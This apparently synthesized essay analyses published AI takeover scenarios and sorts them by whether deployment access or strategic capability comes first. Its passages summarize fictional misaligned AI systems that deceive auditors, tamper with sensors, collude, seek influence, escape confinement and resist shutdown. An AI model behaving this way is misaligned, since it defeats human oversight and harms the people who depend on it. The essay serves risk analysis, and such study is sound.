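# How published AI takeover scenarios order deployment access against strategic capability

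## Two orders of events, and how to tell which one a scenario assumes

An AI takeover scenario describes how artificial intelligence systems with aims that people do not share could come to make the most important decisions about the future. Some scenarios fill only a paragraph, while others run month by month with invented companies and officials. Researchers write them to make an abstract worry specific enough to debate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now both deal with "loss of control".

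Nearly all the accounts feature a system that plans well and is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended. They disagree about what the world looks like when that system becomes dangerous. In Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019), AI is by then doing much of the work of companies and police forces. In the story that most readers took away from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single machine becomes formidable in a world much like today's and must use its own strategic skill to gain access to anything outside its laboratory. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from 2025, the danger arises inside the company that built the system, and people in authority then grant the system the rest of its access.

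Much policy depends on which order of events is closer to the truth. Limits on where people use AI offer real protection if a dangerous system needs wide access to succeed, but very little if it can succeed while confined.

### Access and capability

Deployment access covers everything a system may or can reach: users, company data, money, code, officials, machines. "May" and "can" are different things, and Stix and colleagues keep them apart. Affordances, in their vocabulary, are the resources and opportunities through which a system could affect the world; permissions are the authorizations to use them. An assistant that holds a company's bank login has an affordance. A rule that a clerk must approve every payment withholds the permission. (Such a rule restrains a misaligned system only if something enforces it.)

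Strategic capability is the ability to form and carry out long plans against people who would resist them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it more exactly by three properties. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and executes plans using a model of the world. That model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist could have the first property but lack the other two.

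A rough scale of access has five levels:

1. Confined testing: evaluators run the system on isolated machines.
2. Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use it, often for code or research, before any release or without one.
3. Selected customers or officials: a few outside firms, agencies or ministers get it.
4. General release: anyone can use it, or anyone who pays.
5. Control of institutions or machines: people let it run companies, government offices, factories or weapons without approving each step.

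The levels measure breadth, which is only a loose guide to what a hostile planner could use. A model that writes its own developer's security code is at level 2, but it may be better placed for a takeover than a level 4 chatbot with a hundred million users. A level 3 system might have only one user, a head of government. Each level should therefore be accompanied by a note on what the system can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that risks arise from a model's interactions with resources, people and institutions, as well as from the model itself.

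### Three dates for "turns dangerous"

Suppose that training gives a system adverse aims in March, while evaluators still have it on isolated machines. By June the developer's staff use it every day and it can do great harm. In September a government puts it in charge of military logistics. By December nobody can switch it off. One could reasonably say that the AI became dangerous in March, June or December, which would put the danger at level 1, 2 or 5. People who agree about every event could therefore still disagree about whether danger or deployment came first.

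A reader can tell which order a scenario assumes by writing down the system's access level at three dates: when it acquires adverse aims, when it becomes able to do great harm, and when people can no longer regain control (the point of no return).

The characters in a scenario usually can't see the first date, when the system's aims go bad. Carlsmith counts a system as a problem if it would seek unintended power on any of the inputs it would meet once deployed, so the flaw can exist for years before such an input arrives. Readers can learn from the narration that the aims have gone bad, but nobody in the real world has that source of information.

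The second date is also hard to establish for real systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available evaluations, found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). It found that the evidence on situational awareness, roughly a system's grasp of what it is and its circumstances, remains highly contested. The review attributes its overall verdict of weak plausibility to the immaturity of the tests, not to a finding that the risk is low.

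A deeper difficulty is that the second date depends on access as well as skill. A system that already runs factories needs less skill to do great harm than one that starts with no access. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced systems "have acquired or could independently acquire" enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something sets it off. That wording is sensible for a government preparing for either possibility, but it groups systems that already have the access and capability with systems that could get them on their own, and anyone asking about order needs to separate these cases.

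*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) helps identify the third date. It adopts the international report's definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its incident response scheme on the difference between the two. A scenario reaches the point of no return only when regaining control is impossible. This need not mean extinction, since the paper also mentions dystopias and the complete marginalization of humanity. A scenario that ends in a ruinous but successful shutdown never reaches that point.

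Each date needs two entries for access, one for the dangerous system and one for its weaker predecessors, because their levels can differ. A scenario can describe a world full of AI products at level 4 or 5 while the dangerous system is still at level 2. The predecessors' access still matters because they leave behind connections, accounts and people's habit of trusting them, and a developer that ships the new model as an update to the old product hands over all of these on the same day. Until someone ships it, the new model has only its own access.

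### Three orders and the reversal test

Most scenarios can be sorted using those entries. In the access-first order, people embed AI in companies and governments before it can do great harm. In the capability-first order, a system becomes dangerous while confined and must gain access itself, for example by hacking or persuasion. The staged order combines the two. The system becomes dangerous during internal deployment, when it has little access beyond the developer, and people then give it wider access.

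The reversal test shows how much a scenario depends on its order of events. The reader swaps access and capability, holds the rest fixed, and checks which steps fail. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its false accounts pass the audit. If the AI were confined to a laboratory, that step would fail because there would be no factory and no auditors. In another kind of scenario, a confined system finds a hole in its developer's network and copies itself out. If that system had wide access from the start, the escape would be unnecessary, but it would not fail as a step.

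Reversing the order gives the machine extra access, but it can still break a capability-first scenario, because many of these scenarios depend on surprise. Years of wide use of flawed systems could cause accidents that put people on guard. It is also hard to hold the rest of the scenario fixed, since access brings revenue, dependence and political allies. A scenario that swaps the order without changing any of these may describe a world that could not exist. The test is good for finding the steps a scenario depends on, but it does not measure how likely either version is.

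### The arithmetic

For that, a formula helps. Let D be the arrival of a dangerous misaligned system, A the event that people give it wide access, and S a successful takeover. Then

P(takeover) = P(D) × [P(A|D) × P(S|A) + (1 − P(A|D)) × P(S|no A)]

where both success terms take D as given. The bracket adds two routes to takeover, one for a system that has wide access and one for a system that lacks it. A has to mean access that people grant. A system that breaks out of confinement and then seizes the power grid belongs under "no A"; otherwise the second route would be empty almost by definition, since every successful takeover ends with the machine having access. It follows that access-first and staged scenarios both sit under A, and that the capability-first case is the other route.

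The numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose P(D) is 0.2, P(S|A) is 0.5, and P(S|no A) is 0.05, so a system without access almost always fails. If people give a dangerous system wide access with probability 0.7, the total is 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05), or 7.3%. Lowering the probability of access to 0.2 reduces the total to 2.8%. If P(S|no A) is instead 0.4, so confinement hardly hinders the system, the same change reduces the total only from 9.4% to 8.4%.

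The effect of restricting access is therefore P(D) times the change in P(A|D) times the gap between the two success probabilities. When that gap is small, even a large effort to restrict access has little effect.

That calculation treats P(D) as a constant, but access may well change it. Wide use of weaker systems could lower P(D), because developers would learn from public failures what to fix, or raise it, if the revenue pays for a faster race to the next model. In the first invented case, restricting access would have to raise P(D) from 20% to about 52% before it did more harm than good, so a change in P(D) hardly threatens the conclusion. In the second, a rise to about 22.4% would cancel the whole benefit.

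Published breakdowns of the risk tend to have fewer terms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), on how wars between lesser powers might affect AI safety, uses the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. Carlsmith uses six premises, each conditional on those before it, and the fourth concerns *deployed* systems that seek power in harmful ways. Read literally, neither clearly covers a system that nobody deployed. Yet *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists, among recent loss-of-control incidents, a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face that arose during a model evaluation in July 2026. Omitting the "no A" route amounts to making the substantial claim that its probability is zero.

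The formula has its own omission, harm without an adversary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control both when AI systems undermine control in pursuit of their own goals and when people passively cede it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related line between decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as an overt takeover, and accumulative risk, in which smaller connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. Gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence although no AI planned it, involves neither D in the required sense nor S, so the formula assigns it zero probability, however likely it is.

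### Clarke and Martin's classification

The most systematic earlier attempt to sort these stories dates from September 2021, when Clarke and Martin compared seven of them. They argued that three features were enough to tell the seven apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or increase gradually, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems' aims went wrong. In an outer alignment failure, developers train the system on a poor objective, such as lower *reported* crime, and it pursues that objective faithfully. In an inner alignment failure, the system ends up with some other goal that arose during training.

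Access is not among the three, or on their longer list of secondary variables, which includes competitive pressure, the mechanism that makes a takeover irreversible, and how similar the AI systems are to one another. But it can be inferred from what they say about each system's starting position, and the last column of this table shows those inferences.

| Scenario | Speed | Starting position for takeover | Implied order |
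|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the familiar reading of Bostrom) | Fast | Almost nothing; the system must escape unless someone releases it | Capability-first |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Strong, after developers share the technology and the systems build up industry | Nearest to staged |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | No overt takeover; people delegate until control is gone | Access-first |
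| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Strong, from inside the economy | Access-first |
| Production Web (Critch) | Slow | Strong, from inside the economy | Access-first |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Wide deployment, plus a crisis that weakens people | Access-first |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Slow | The resources of one leading project | Mixed |

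Speed and order mostly go together in these scenarios, but Flash economy is an exception. It counts as fast because several systems become superintelligent within months, yet they cannot take over until they have spent a year or more out in the world, building industry and making people dependent on them. Kokotajlo's scenario is hard to classify for a different reason. AI of many kinds already works throughout the economy when one system buys more computing hardware, improves itself and surpasses the rest. Its predecessors and rivals had wide access early, but its own decisive capability came late and from a narrower base.

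A companion post compared four assumptions that each scenario needs: the crucial decisions people must get wrong, the competitive pressure to keep deploying, the capabilities the AI needs for takeover, and what Clarke and Martin called the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how far piecemeal fixes can correct a system's behaviour. These assumptions trade off against each other. A slow scenario relies on competitive pressure to explain why people go on deploying dangerous systems for years, sometimes after visible accidents. A fast scenario doesn't need that explanation, but it needs an AI able to win from a very weak position. Hackability matters mainly in slow scenarios, and the danger is greatest when fixes work on weak systems, people hand over more as a result, and the fixes then stop working. If fixes always work there is no disaster, and if they never work the early accidents may frighten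 people into stopping.

This second post comes closest to addressing the order of access explicitly. It says that people initially give the systems power in the slow scenarios, whereas the systems must seize it in the fast ones. This is nearly the distinction between access-first and capability-first, but the post treats it as a consequence of speed. It therefore has no separate category for the staged order, in which the capability comes early and people still give the systems power.

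Clarke and Martin also claimed that surveyed experts had attributed 50% of existential catastrophes from AI to the first three scenarios on their list (brain in a box and the two parts of "What failure looks like"). The figure comes from the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Clarke ran in August 2020 with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and got 75 replies. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was that each scenario was responsible. The options were the three takeover scenarios, war, deliberate misuse, and a catch-all for anything else. The median respondent's total for the three takeover scenarios was 50%.

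So the 50% is a share of catastrophes, not the probability that one will happen, and even the share is uncertain. Median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" was highest at 20%, but at least one respondent gave 70% or more for every option. Respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is also six years old, and even then 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field.

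The survey also doesn't show which order respondents assumed. The "Superintelligence" option described a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of world domination. The option for part 2 described several AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking, and that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Neither option specified what the systems had access to beforehand, so respondents could have chosen the same one whether they pictured a system confined to a laboratory or one already in use in every office.

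### What a story can prove

A coherent scenario shows that its steps can follow one another without contradiction, which is some reply to a critic who says that no such path exists. Writing one also forces an author to specify details that a general argument can leave vague, including who gave the system access and when.

A detailed scenario cannot show that its path is likely. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but, unless it was certain anyway, less probable, because it is one more thing that has to come true. Ten steps with a 90% chance each, given the ones before, all happen about 35% of the time. For the same reason, refuting one detail only slightly weakens the case for the broader path if similar events could lead to the same result. If the named official would never have signed that particular order, a critic still has to ask whether someone else would have signed a similar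 one. Clarke and Martin suggested a related check, in which a scenario is less plausible if many separate decisions must all go wrong than if it still happens when some of them go right.

Carlsmith partly avoids the problem by assigning probabilities to broad premises that many different stories would satisfy, instead of narrating one story. Multiplying the probabilities of his six premises gave roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% using the same premises.

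## Scenarios in which AI already runs companies and institutions when control is lost

In *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, companies and governments adopt AI because it is useful and keep adopting it because their rivals do. Christiano wrote the piece to replace a picture he thought was probably wrong, in which one powerful, malicious machine takes its makers by surprise and soon overpowers everyone else.

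When a reader proposed other scenarios under the post, Christiano explained that he had stayed close to business as usual because some people reject the idea of AI risk when they doubt that AI will improve very suddenly or that a war will make everything worse. A story without those features lets them see whether they have any other objection. This is the best case for the access-first order, since the story doesn't require anyone to make an extraordinary blunder or a machine to break out of a laboratory.

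### Goals that are easy to measure

Part 1 of the post starts by noting that trial and error works only on goals that someone can measure fairly soon. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to learn this way, because no quick measurement separates good help from bad. Christiano expects machine learning to improve persuasion much faster than this kind of help. He sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

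In his chronology, people first give AI a measurable version of each job. Companies ask it for profit, and police forces ask it for fewer complaints and a public that reports feeling safe. When a measure produces bad results, people improve it or forbid the abuse. But profit increasingly comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police systems suppress complaints and hide their failures. Investors who want to change the world with their wealth get advisers who only make them believe they have. Eventually repairing the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they automate it, and the automated process also pursues something easy to measure.

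Wide access makes deployment hard to stop in this story, because a state that slows it falls behind economically and militarily. Wide access also hides the failure. The automated economy is good at looking prosperous, and people do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Part 1 anticipates the work of Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment in that no AI needs a plan to take over.

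### Correlated automation failure

Part 2 adds systems that seek influence, which Christiano uses in a broad sense that includes control of an army as well as persuasion. Training tries out a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well leads people to rely on it. If a developer responds by favouring systems that seem honest, an influence-seeking system has a reason to seem honest.

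Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that they would be common. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost always, even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

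The influence-seeking AI systems are useful at first, earning money for their owners and giving reasonable policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People understand the general problem, but they can't determine how large the overall risk is, and prevention is expensive.

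Society then reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. Until then, good behaviour brought the systems more influence, but now they stand to gain more from being in a strong position after a catastrophe. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures. Those failures push other systems into conditions unlike their training, and frightened people add failures of their own. Christiano also gives a quiet version, in which military leaders one day issue an order and it isn't carried out. Any emergency response would have to rely on the same automated systems.

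One commenter under the post questioned why the failures should be correlated, arguing that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so should police one another. The commenter added that every world leader today could in principle stage a coup on the same day, which doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied with the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders broke away without especially strong agreement among themselves. The first commenter thought coordination looked difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

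Correlation can also arise by accident. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how a single unusual input can make a whole group of similar AI agents fail at once. To a person monitoring the group, the shared error looks like agreement. This would explain a cascade of malfunctions, but it doesn't show that many systems would bid for power together. Copies of one influence-seeking model facing the same crisis, however, might each reach the same decision without communicating.

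The post's mild language misled some readers. One commenter complained that a Vox article had described both parts as involving no robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in part 2, though he expected people to lose control before such an army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail. He also said that part 1 could look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following on the order of a year after things went off course, so an access-first story can move quickly once AI is in place.

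### Sensors that report only good news

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is Christiano's more detailed version. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, but also that society is more competent, so the disaster doesn't depend on people being careless.

AI starts by running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and AI investment systems finance further automation. Military contractors use AI to design drones. Before long people can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge the systems by results, such as the money in an account or the safety of a city in a war game. Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications and make it appear safe.

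Engineers fix these problems by penalising a system whenever someone later discovers a fraud, auditing the auditors, and pointing a hundred other cameras at any camera that somebody might tamper with. The systems learn to ensure that nothing will look suspicious next year either. Later, untraceable drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, until new rules and more surveillance make it possible to hold someone responsible for each attack. AI systems build and maintain the surveillance, and people don't understand how it works but can see that they are fairly safe.

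For a time, people can still shut everything down, but they don't, because a country that stopped alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can forecast well what would follow if China continued. Later they lose that option. The AI watchdogs trained to find alarming patterns always find some, and investigators can no longer tell real alarms from false ones. Even after taking a factory apart, they may not know what its machines are for.

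At the end of the scenario, AI systems tamper with or destroy sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report. Deployment access gives them the means to do this, but its main effect in the plot is to hide the failure, because AI builds both the factories and the instruments used to inspect them. The point of no return comes well before the violence, when people can no longer check the sensors without help from the AI systems, and it passes unnoticed.

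### Competition as the driving force

In Christiano's stories, competition keeps people from stopping. Andrew Critch made competition central to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end no matter who carries out each step, and it recovers from disturbances. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The person in front may change and someone may wander off, but the straggler soon catches up and the group still gets there.

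Competition to produce drives the "Production Web" scenario. Several technology companies sell management software that analyses a client's cash flow and communications and recommends decisions. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then begin trading with one another and with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Together, these companies soon need no outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of them, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

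Banks are too slow for the new companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves governments without a paper trail. Meanwhile, consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case because antitrust policy mainly targets harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

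Critch retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and some people ask their governments for a shutdown. Governments could carry it out only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance.

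Competition can't be the whole explanation. Shareholders also need to breathe, so a company whose AI faithfully served them would have no reason to destroy the atmosphere and might lobby for a rule to restrain its competitors. Critch's companies behave otherwise because they are misaligned. Their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that date from the early days of the software boom. Competition explains why people install such systems everywhere before they understand them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* therefore recommends work both on giving AI systems strong preferences against human marginalization and on reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

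### Why no single system has to be a brilliant planner

A confined AI system trying to take over must first obtain money, equipment, allies and a way to avoid notice. In scenarios where AI already runs companies and institutions, people have already provided all of these. A construction company's AI, for example, already controls the cranes, and people trust it because it has been useful for years. Because people inspect AI with the help of other AI, much of the concealment happens without any system plotting it. Thousands of systems each carry out a small part of the process for ordinary business reasons.

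Takeover in these scenarios still requires capable AI. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* says it hardly matters how much the systems rely on planning or deduction, but Christiano also assumed that they could handle long-term goals well enough for every competitor to need them. To seize control at the end, the systems must act quickly and skilfully against many sensors at once. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes AI systems that have deep expertise in their own fields, think very quickly and exist in great numbers. His stories do not require one system to plan in advance how to get from nothing to control of the world.

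An AI with the wrong kind of access may cause a catastrophe without any strategic skill. In Critch's "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's arsenals, and each will annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the retaliation is automatic or depends on officers who believe the alarm. The scenario is an accident of deterrence rather than a takeover, because no AI in it seeks power.

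A more recent scenario roughly illustrates how access can substitute for ability. In January 2026, two campaigning groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress on dangerous capabilities and links it to four kinds of takeover. In its scenario *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, AI systems that people have deployed in different roles collude and together bring about a takeover or a loss of human control.

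TakeOverBench lists three capabilities for this scenario: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. It lists six for takeover by persuasion and seven for takeover with weapons of mass destruction. Both longer lists include hacking and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself), which colluding systems that already hold powerful positions don't need. Counting capabilities is a crude way to compare scenarios, since the site lists only one, AI development, for takeover by self-improvement. Political strategy is also a demanding requirement, and Christiano's automated factories could do without it.

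*Releasing TakeOverBench.com* concedes that takeover scenarios have received little serious academic attention, and that nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to take over. The site set 100% on one of its scales at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In a discussion of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures the length of task AI can complete, cited a much higher figure, 40 hours, as an initial guess at a warning threshold, partly for "rogue replication". A system that replicates on its own must survive without its owners' help, so even a good threshold for that might be too high for systems whose owners have already put them in charge of something.

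None of the authors uses the five-level scale of access, so the entries in this table are inferences from the plots.

| Story | Access when aims go wrong | Access when great harm becomes possible | Access at the point of no return | What access mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Levels 1–2, during training | Level 5 | Level 5, with no clear date | Hides the failure and makes stopping costly |
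| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Levels 1–2, during training | Level 5 | Level 5, by the time of the crisis | Supplies the means |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Levels 1–2, during training | Level 5 | Level 5, before machines seize the sensors | Hides the failure |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Production Web | Level 4, early in the software boom | Level 5 | Level 5, once the companies are self-sufficient | Makes shutdown costly |

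In Christiano's stories, each system probably has bad aims before anyone deploys it, although its predecessors may already be at level 4 or 5. The stories are still access-first, because the systems can't do great harm until people have embedded them.

### What happens when capability comes first

Highly capable misaligned systems might instead appear while people still run the offices, factories and armies. Christiano considered a similar case in *What failure looks like*. He wrote that faster AI progress makes broad deployment less likely, and that fast enough progress moves his expectations towards the picture he was criticising. He thought the basic problems would be essentially the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory.

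That is about half right for part 1. A developer that judges a model by its test scores can still get one that is merely good at scoring well. But human reasoning has not yet lost its influence over society, nobody depends on the model for food or defence, and its developer can switch it off and lose only a product. The developer still has a reason to trust a system that it shouldn't, and a staged scenario might begin that way.

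Without wide deployment, the argument for influence-seeking in part 2 still holds almost entirely, because it concerns training, and Christiano says that it applies within a single computer as well as across an economy. But the scenario loses its correlated failure, because there are few automated systems to fail together. An influence-seeker in a laboratory would have to behave well until people deployed it, as in the staged order, or escape on its own, which would make the scenario capability-first.

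*Another (outer) alignment failure story* loses more of its plot when the order is reversed. Without drones and automated factories, there are no public incidents, no patches and no large surveillance system. Rivalry with China could still discourage a government from halting research, but halting would mean giving up a future advantage rather than the systems that already defend the country. One variation that Christiano mentions is less affected by the reversal. If a system's goal concerns only the data that goes into its own training, it only needs to seize the hardware it runs on, and an internally deployed system is already much closer to that hardware than to the world's cameras.

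Critch's Production Web scenario needs a market to start. His variations on it change which jobs AI takes first and which institutions keep up, but in all of them AI spreads through the economy before it becomes dangerous. A faster version, the "flash economy", comes closest to reversing that order. On day 1 a company releases open-source bargaining software, which others use to build automated trading organisations. By day 90 many of these can model human institutions extremely reliably, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company.

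Before the AI systems take over, they have mines and robots built for them, win people over with free houses, and arrange the removal of all nuclear weapons early in the second year. They cover the Earth with factories only after that. In this version, the systems are generally released before they gain the dangerous capability, so they are already at level 4 when they become dangerous, but most of the dependence on them comes later. If the company had kept its software in-house, the systems would have had nobody to bargain with.

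Reversing the order leaves the explanations of how AI becomes misaligned and why people are slow to see it, but removes most of the explanation of why they can't stop it. The stories are mainly an argument that takeover is likely given wide access, and they offer little support for a high chance of takeover without it. Much faster AI progress would leave less time for adoption, but Christiano thought it would make his 2021 story much scarier, mostly because people would have less time to solve the problems.

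### Why warning incidents might not stop deployment

In access-first scenarios, people usually see plenty of evidence that something is wrong, so a critic can fairly ask why anyone would keep handing over factories and armies to AI. AI-run companies that embezzle and drones that kidnap people would frighten voters, and governments have shown restraint with other dangerous inventions. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nuclear powers have fought many wars.

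Christiano's main reply is that people do respond, and that their response works for a while. Each patch in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* removes the failure that prompted it but leaves the cause, which is that developers train systems to produce good measurements. After the false quarterly report, a factory's AI faces a penalty for any false figure that someone later corrects, but not for those that go uncorrected. This exception matters little while people can discover nearly everything. It matters more as the economy becomes harder to follow, and by then a long record of successful repairs gives people a reason to hand over more to AI.

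*What failure looks like* adds that society may need a clear warning before it can organise an expensive response, and that it may never see a medium-sized failure if it handles small ones well. Fixing small failures can therefore remove the evidence that would have justified a halt. People may also misread the failures that do occur. Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all, so investigators could treat a system's bid for influence as another badly chosen target and correct only the target.

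*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues more bluntly that humanity's response may be extremely incompetent. It cites an OpenAI training run in which a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. The company had told its human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. This example shows how late people can discover a fault, but it is weaker evidence about patching, because the error was obvious once someone looked and had a single cause that engineers could remove.

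How well these replies work depends on the pace of change. Christiano set his 2021 story in a world with about three years between "kind of weird" and the singularity, the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. He guessed that the actual gap would be between three and 30 years, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary. He also left out the alignment research people would do in those years, some of it with powerful AI assistants.

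A commenter on the 2019 post argued that halfway outcomes are unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano thought the typical failure would be less extreme, with people solving enough of the problem to avoid the most overt disasters for a long time. If the commenter is right, incidents are most useful early, while people can still check whether a repair has fixed the underlying cause. AI companies' release decisions are better evidence than any scenario of whether they would use that time to check.

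## Gradual disempowerment: loss of influence without an AI plan

Christiano's and Critch's stories depend on AI systems having the wrong aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar automated economy but drops most of that requirement. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system does what its owner asks and AI never improves in a sudden jump. Companies, officials and consumers would keep choosing AI over people, usually for sensible reasons.

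### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions today broadly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions depend on people. A business needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs someone to repeat it. They call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and suspect that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

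In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Anyone who wanted to make money there has mostly had to hire people or sell to them.

If AI does more of the work and thinking, institutions depend less on people. People's deliberate control over institutions weakens too, because a strike does little harm to an employer that can quickly replace the strikers with AI. Where an institution already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than human staff did. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so losing influence over one worsens the losses in the others. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

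According to Kulveit and colleagues, earlier machines didn't have this effect because each took over a narrow task and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. They expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave few jobs to move to. Their account therefore requires capable AI, but the AI only has to be good at economic work. A system could displace an insurance claims handler by doing the job better, even if it couldn't work out how to gain power.

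The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own goals.

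### From wages to an unresponsive state

Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims staff with AI. Its costs fall, so its rivals make the same change. The government collects less income tax from claims handlers and more tax from the insurers' profits, and its budget may improve. But it now gains little revenue from educating future claims handlers or keeping them healthy.

The former staff now live on state payments, and the government no longer relies on their taxes. A later government could therefore cut the payments or restrict protest and lose hardly any revenue. If it has also automated its police and army, there are no officers left who might refuse an order. The insurers can also spend some of their profits on lobbying for lighter rules and on media that favour automation, which makes the next industry easier to automate.

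Kulveit and colleagues support the political part of this chain with history. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. The modern comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and rely less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, and the comparison is stronger without it. An oil monarchy can keep its citizens comfortable and still give them very little say, which is roughly what relative disempowerment means. But citizens of a rentier state lose influence to human rulers, so the comparison offers no evidence that the rulers would lose theirs.

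*Position* recommends that governments pass a "token tax", a kind of robot tax, before they lose all incentive to do so. The urgency makes sense if the causal chain is right. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one area can shift the burden to another. If the state distributes the wealth AI produces, people keep an income but depend even more on the state, while the state has less and less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues still list taxes on AI revenue among the possible measures, but they expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps.

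### Whether culture goes first

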